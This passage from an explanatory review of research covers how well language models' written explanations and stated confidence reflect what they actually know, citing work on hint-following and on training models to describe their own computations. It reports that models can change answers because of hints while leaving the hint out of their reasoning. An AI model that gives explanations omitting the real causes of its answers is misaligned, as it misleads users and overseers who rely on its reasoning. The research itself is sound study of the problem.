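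The doubts a model writes are not a dependable warning either. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that models often remain overconfident in their final answers even after writing that the information is insufficient. But *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer reasoning tended to come with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. A model's stated confidence can therefore fall on questions it finds difficult, but forcing it to write more does not reliably make that confidence more accurate.

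### Reasons for either answer

A fluent explanation is weak evidence that a model knows its answer is right, because the model can usually defend a wrong answer too. Becker and Soatto gave GPT-3.5 right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions and asked it to explain why each answer could be correct. They then measured the probability the model assigned to its own explanations. The average was slightly higher for right answers, but the two groups overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart.

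Asking the model to judge the explanations worked better, but only partly. The model gave some explanations for wrong answers distinctly low probabilities of being correct, but it rated others as highly as explanations for right answers. The wording of the question also mattered. On MMLU, the model's replies did not separate explanations for right answers from those for wrong ones when the researchers instead asked whether an explanation was the most likely one, or whether it completely described the question.

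Explanations were more informative when the model wrote them before choosing an answer. With GPT-3.5, stable explanations had an average AUROC of 0.800 when the explanation came before the answer and 0.766 when it came after. An explanation written afterwards justifies a choice the model has already made, so it may reveal less about whether another choice was better.

Because a model can defend any answer, one method asks it to argue for every option, then shows it all the arguments and asks for probabilities. Becker and Soatto built their own version, which had an average AUROC of 0.67 and separated right from wrong answers less well than stable explanations did. But its calibration error was lower on four of the five datasets. Showing the model arguments for the alternatives apparently made it less overconfident but not much better at recognising its errors.

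### Explanations that omit the real cause

A written explanation can also be sensible, and even correct, without describing how the model reached its answer. In an early demonstration, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that models' step-by-step explanations can systematically leave out influences that determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) reported the same problem in models trained to reason at length. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and found that a model could change its answer because of a hint without mentioning the hint in its written reasoning.

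A model that copies a hint may not know the answer. Suppose a question about Australia's capital ends with "Hint: Canberra", and the guessing model answers "Canberra" because of the hint. It can then explain that Canberra was chosen as a compromise between two rival cities. Everything in the explanation is true, but the model would have answered "Sydney" if the hint had been "Sydney". A reader could discover this by removing the hint and asking again, but not by checking the explanation's facts and logic.

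Readers are unlikely to notice the omission, since people tend to trust longer explanations more whether or not the answer is right. Checks on the explanation's logic are also unlikely to catch it, because they cover only what the model wrote. Finding what the model left out requires changing the input or, as with attribution graphs, examining the model's computation.

### Training models to describe their own computations

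If models leave out the causes of their answers by default, training might teach them to report those causes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which first appeared in November 2025, tested this with three kinds of question whose answers they could check:

- What does an internal feature respond to? A feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for instance, responds to city names. The researchers compared the model's descriptions with existing descriptions in a public database.
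- What happens if part of the computation is replaced? The researchers took activations from "Rome is the capital of", inserted them while the model processed "Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed, for example from "France" to "Italy".
- Would the answer change without a hint? The researchers added "Hint: B" or a similar hint to MMLU questions, then removed it and ran the model again.

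In each case, they trained a copy of the model on the measured results to answer such questions in words, then tested it on new examples. They also trained a different model to explain the first one. The table gives a similarity score out of 100 for the feature descriptions and, for the other two tasks, the percentage of descriptions that were exactly right.

| What the model described | Copy of the same model | Different model | Same model without training |
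|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| Replaced activations | 64 | 54 | 5 |
| Removed hints | 83 | 58 | 9 |

The feature scores come from another language model, whose scores matched people's judgements about 81% of the time. Li, Guo and colleagues also tested how well each description predicted where a feature would be active in new text. The trained model's descriptions did slightly better than the ones in the database.

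The untrained model's explanations were poor in the tests with hints. Removing the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer in roughly half of the cases, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6%. When the answer did change, the model named the new answer correctly about 10% of the time.

Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that a model has some privileged access to its own workings, because a copy of the model explained them better than a different model did. However, a different model with similar internals may explain them just as well. Llama 3 8B described the features of Llama 3.1 8B as well as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B did, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did somewhat worse.

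The training makes written explanations more faithful, but only on the kinds of questions it covers. All the hints had the same simple form, and the study does not show that a model trained on them would report other influences, such as a misleading sentence in a document. The trained copy also describes the original model's behaviour, which may differ from the copy's behaviour after training. Li, Guo and colleagues say such explanations should always be checked against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

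When a model correctly reports whether its answer depends on a hint, the report is evidence about what the model knows. If the model would have answered differently without the hint, its answer does not independently confirm the hint. If it would have given the same answer, that answer has some other basis, which could be knowledge or a learned mistake.

### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

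Outside such controlled tests, it is hard to tell which written explanations are faithful. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) compared two automatic measures of faithfulness. One combines three tests, including whether the model's answer changes when an explanation is rewritten to support another answer. The other uses a single test of that kind. The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations, as often as two unrelated measures would if one of them rated half of the explanations faithful.

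The study mainly compared explanations from different sources. Four models answered questions from six datasets after seeing six worked examples with explanations written by people, by the same model or by another language model. Only two of the datasets had explanations written by people. The researchers measured the effect on accuracy, so the results do not show which explanations are the best guide to confidence.

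Adding explanations written by GPT-4o-mini to the worked examples raised average accuracy on five of the six datasets, while adding the models' own explanations lowered it on four. Each model's worked examples were questions it had first got wrong, and it wrote its explanations after being given the right answer. This again shows that a model can explain an answer it didn't know beforehand.

Choosing the explanations that scored highest for faithfulness raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, with either measure. Choosing the lowest-scoring ones reduced it by 3.5 points with one measure and 4.1 with the other. But the 4.1-point drop comes entirely from a 38-point fall on school maths problems. On the other five datasets, the explanations that this measure rated least faithful raised accuracy by almost three points on average.
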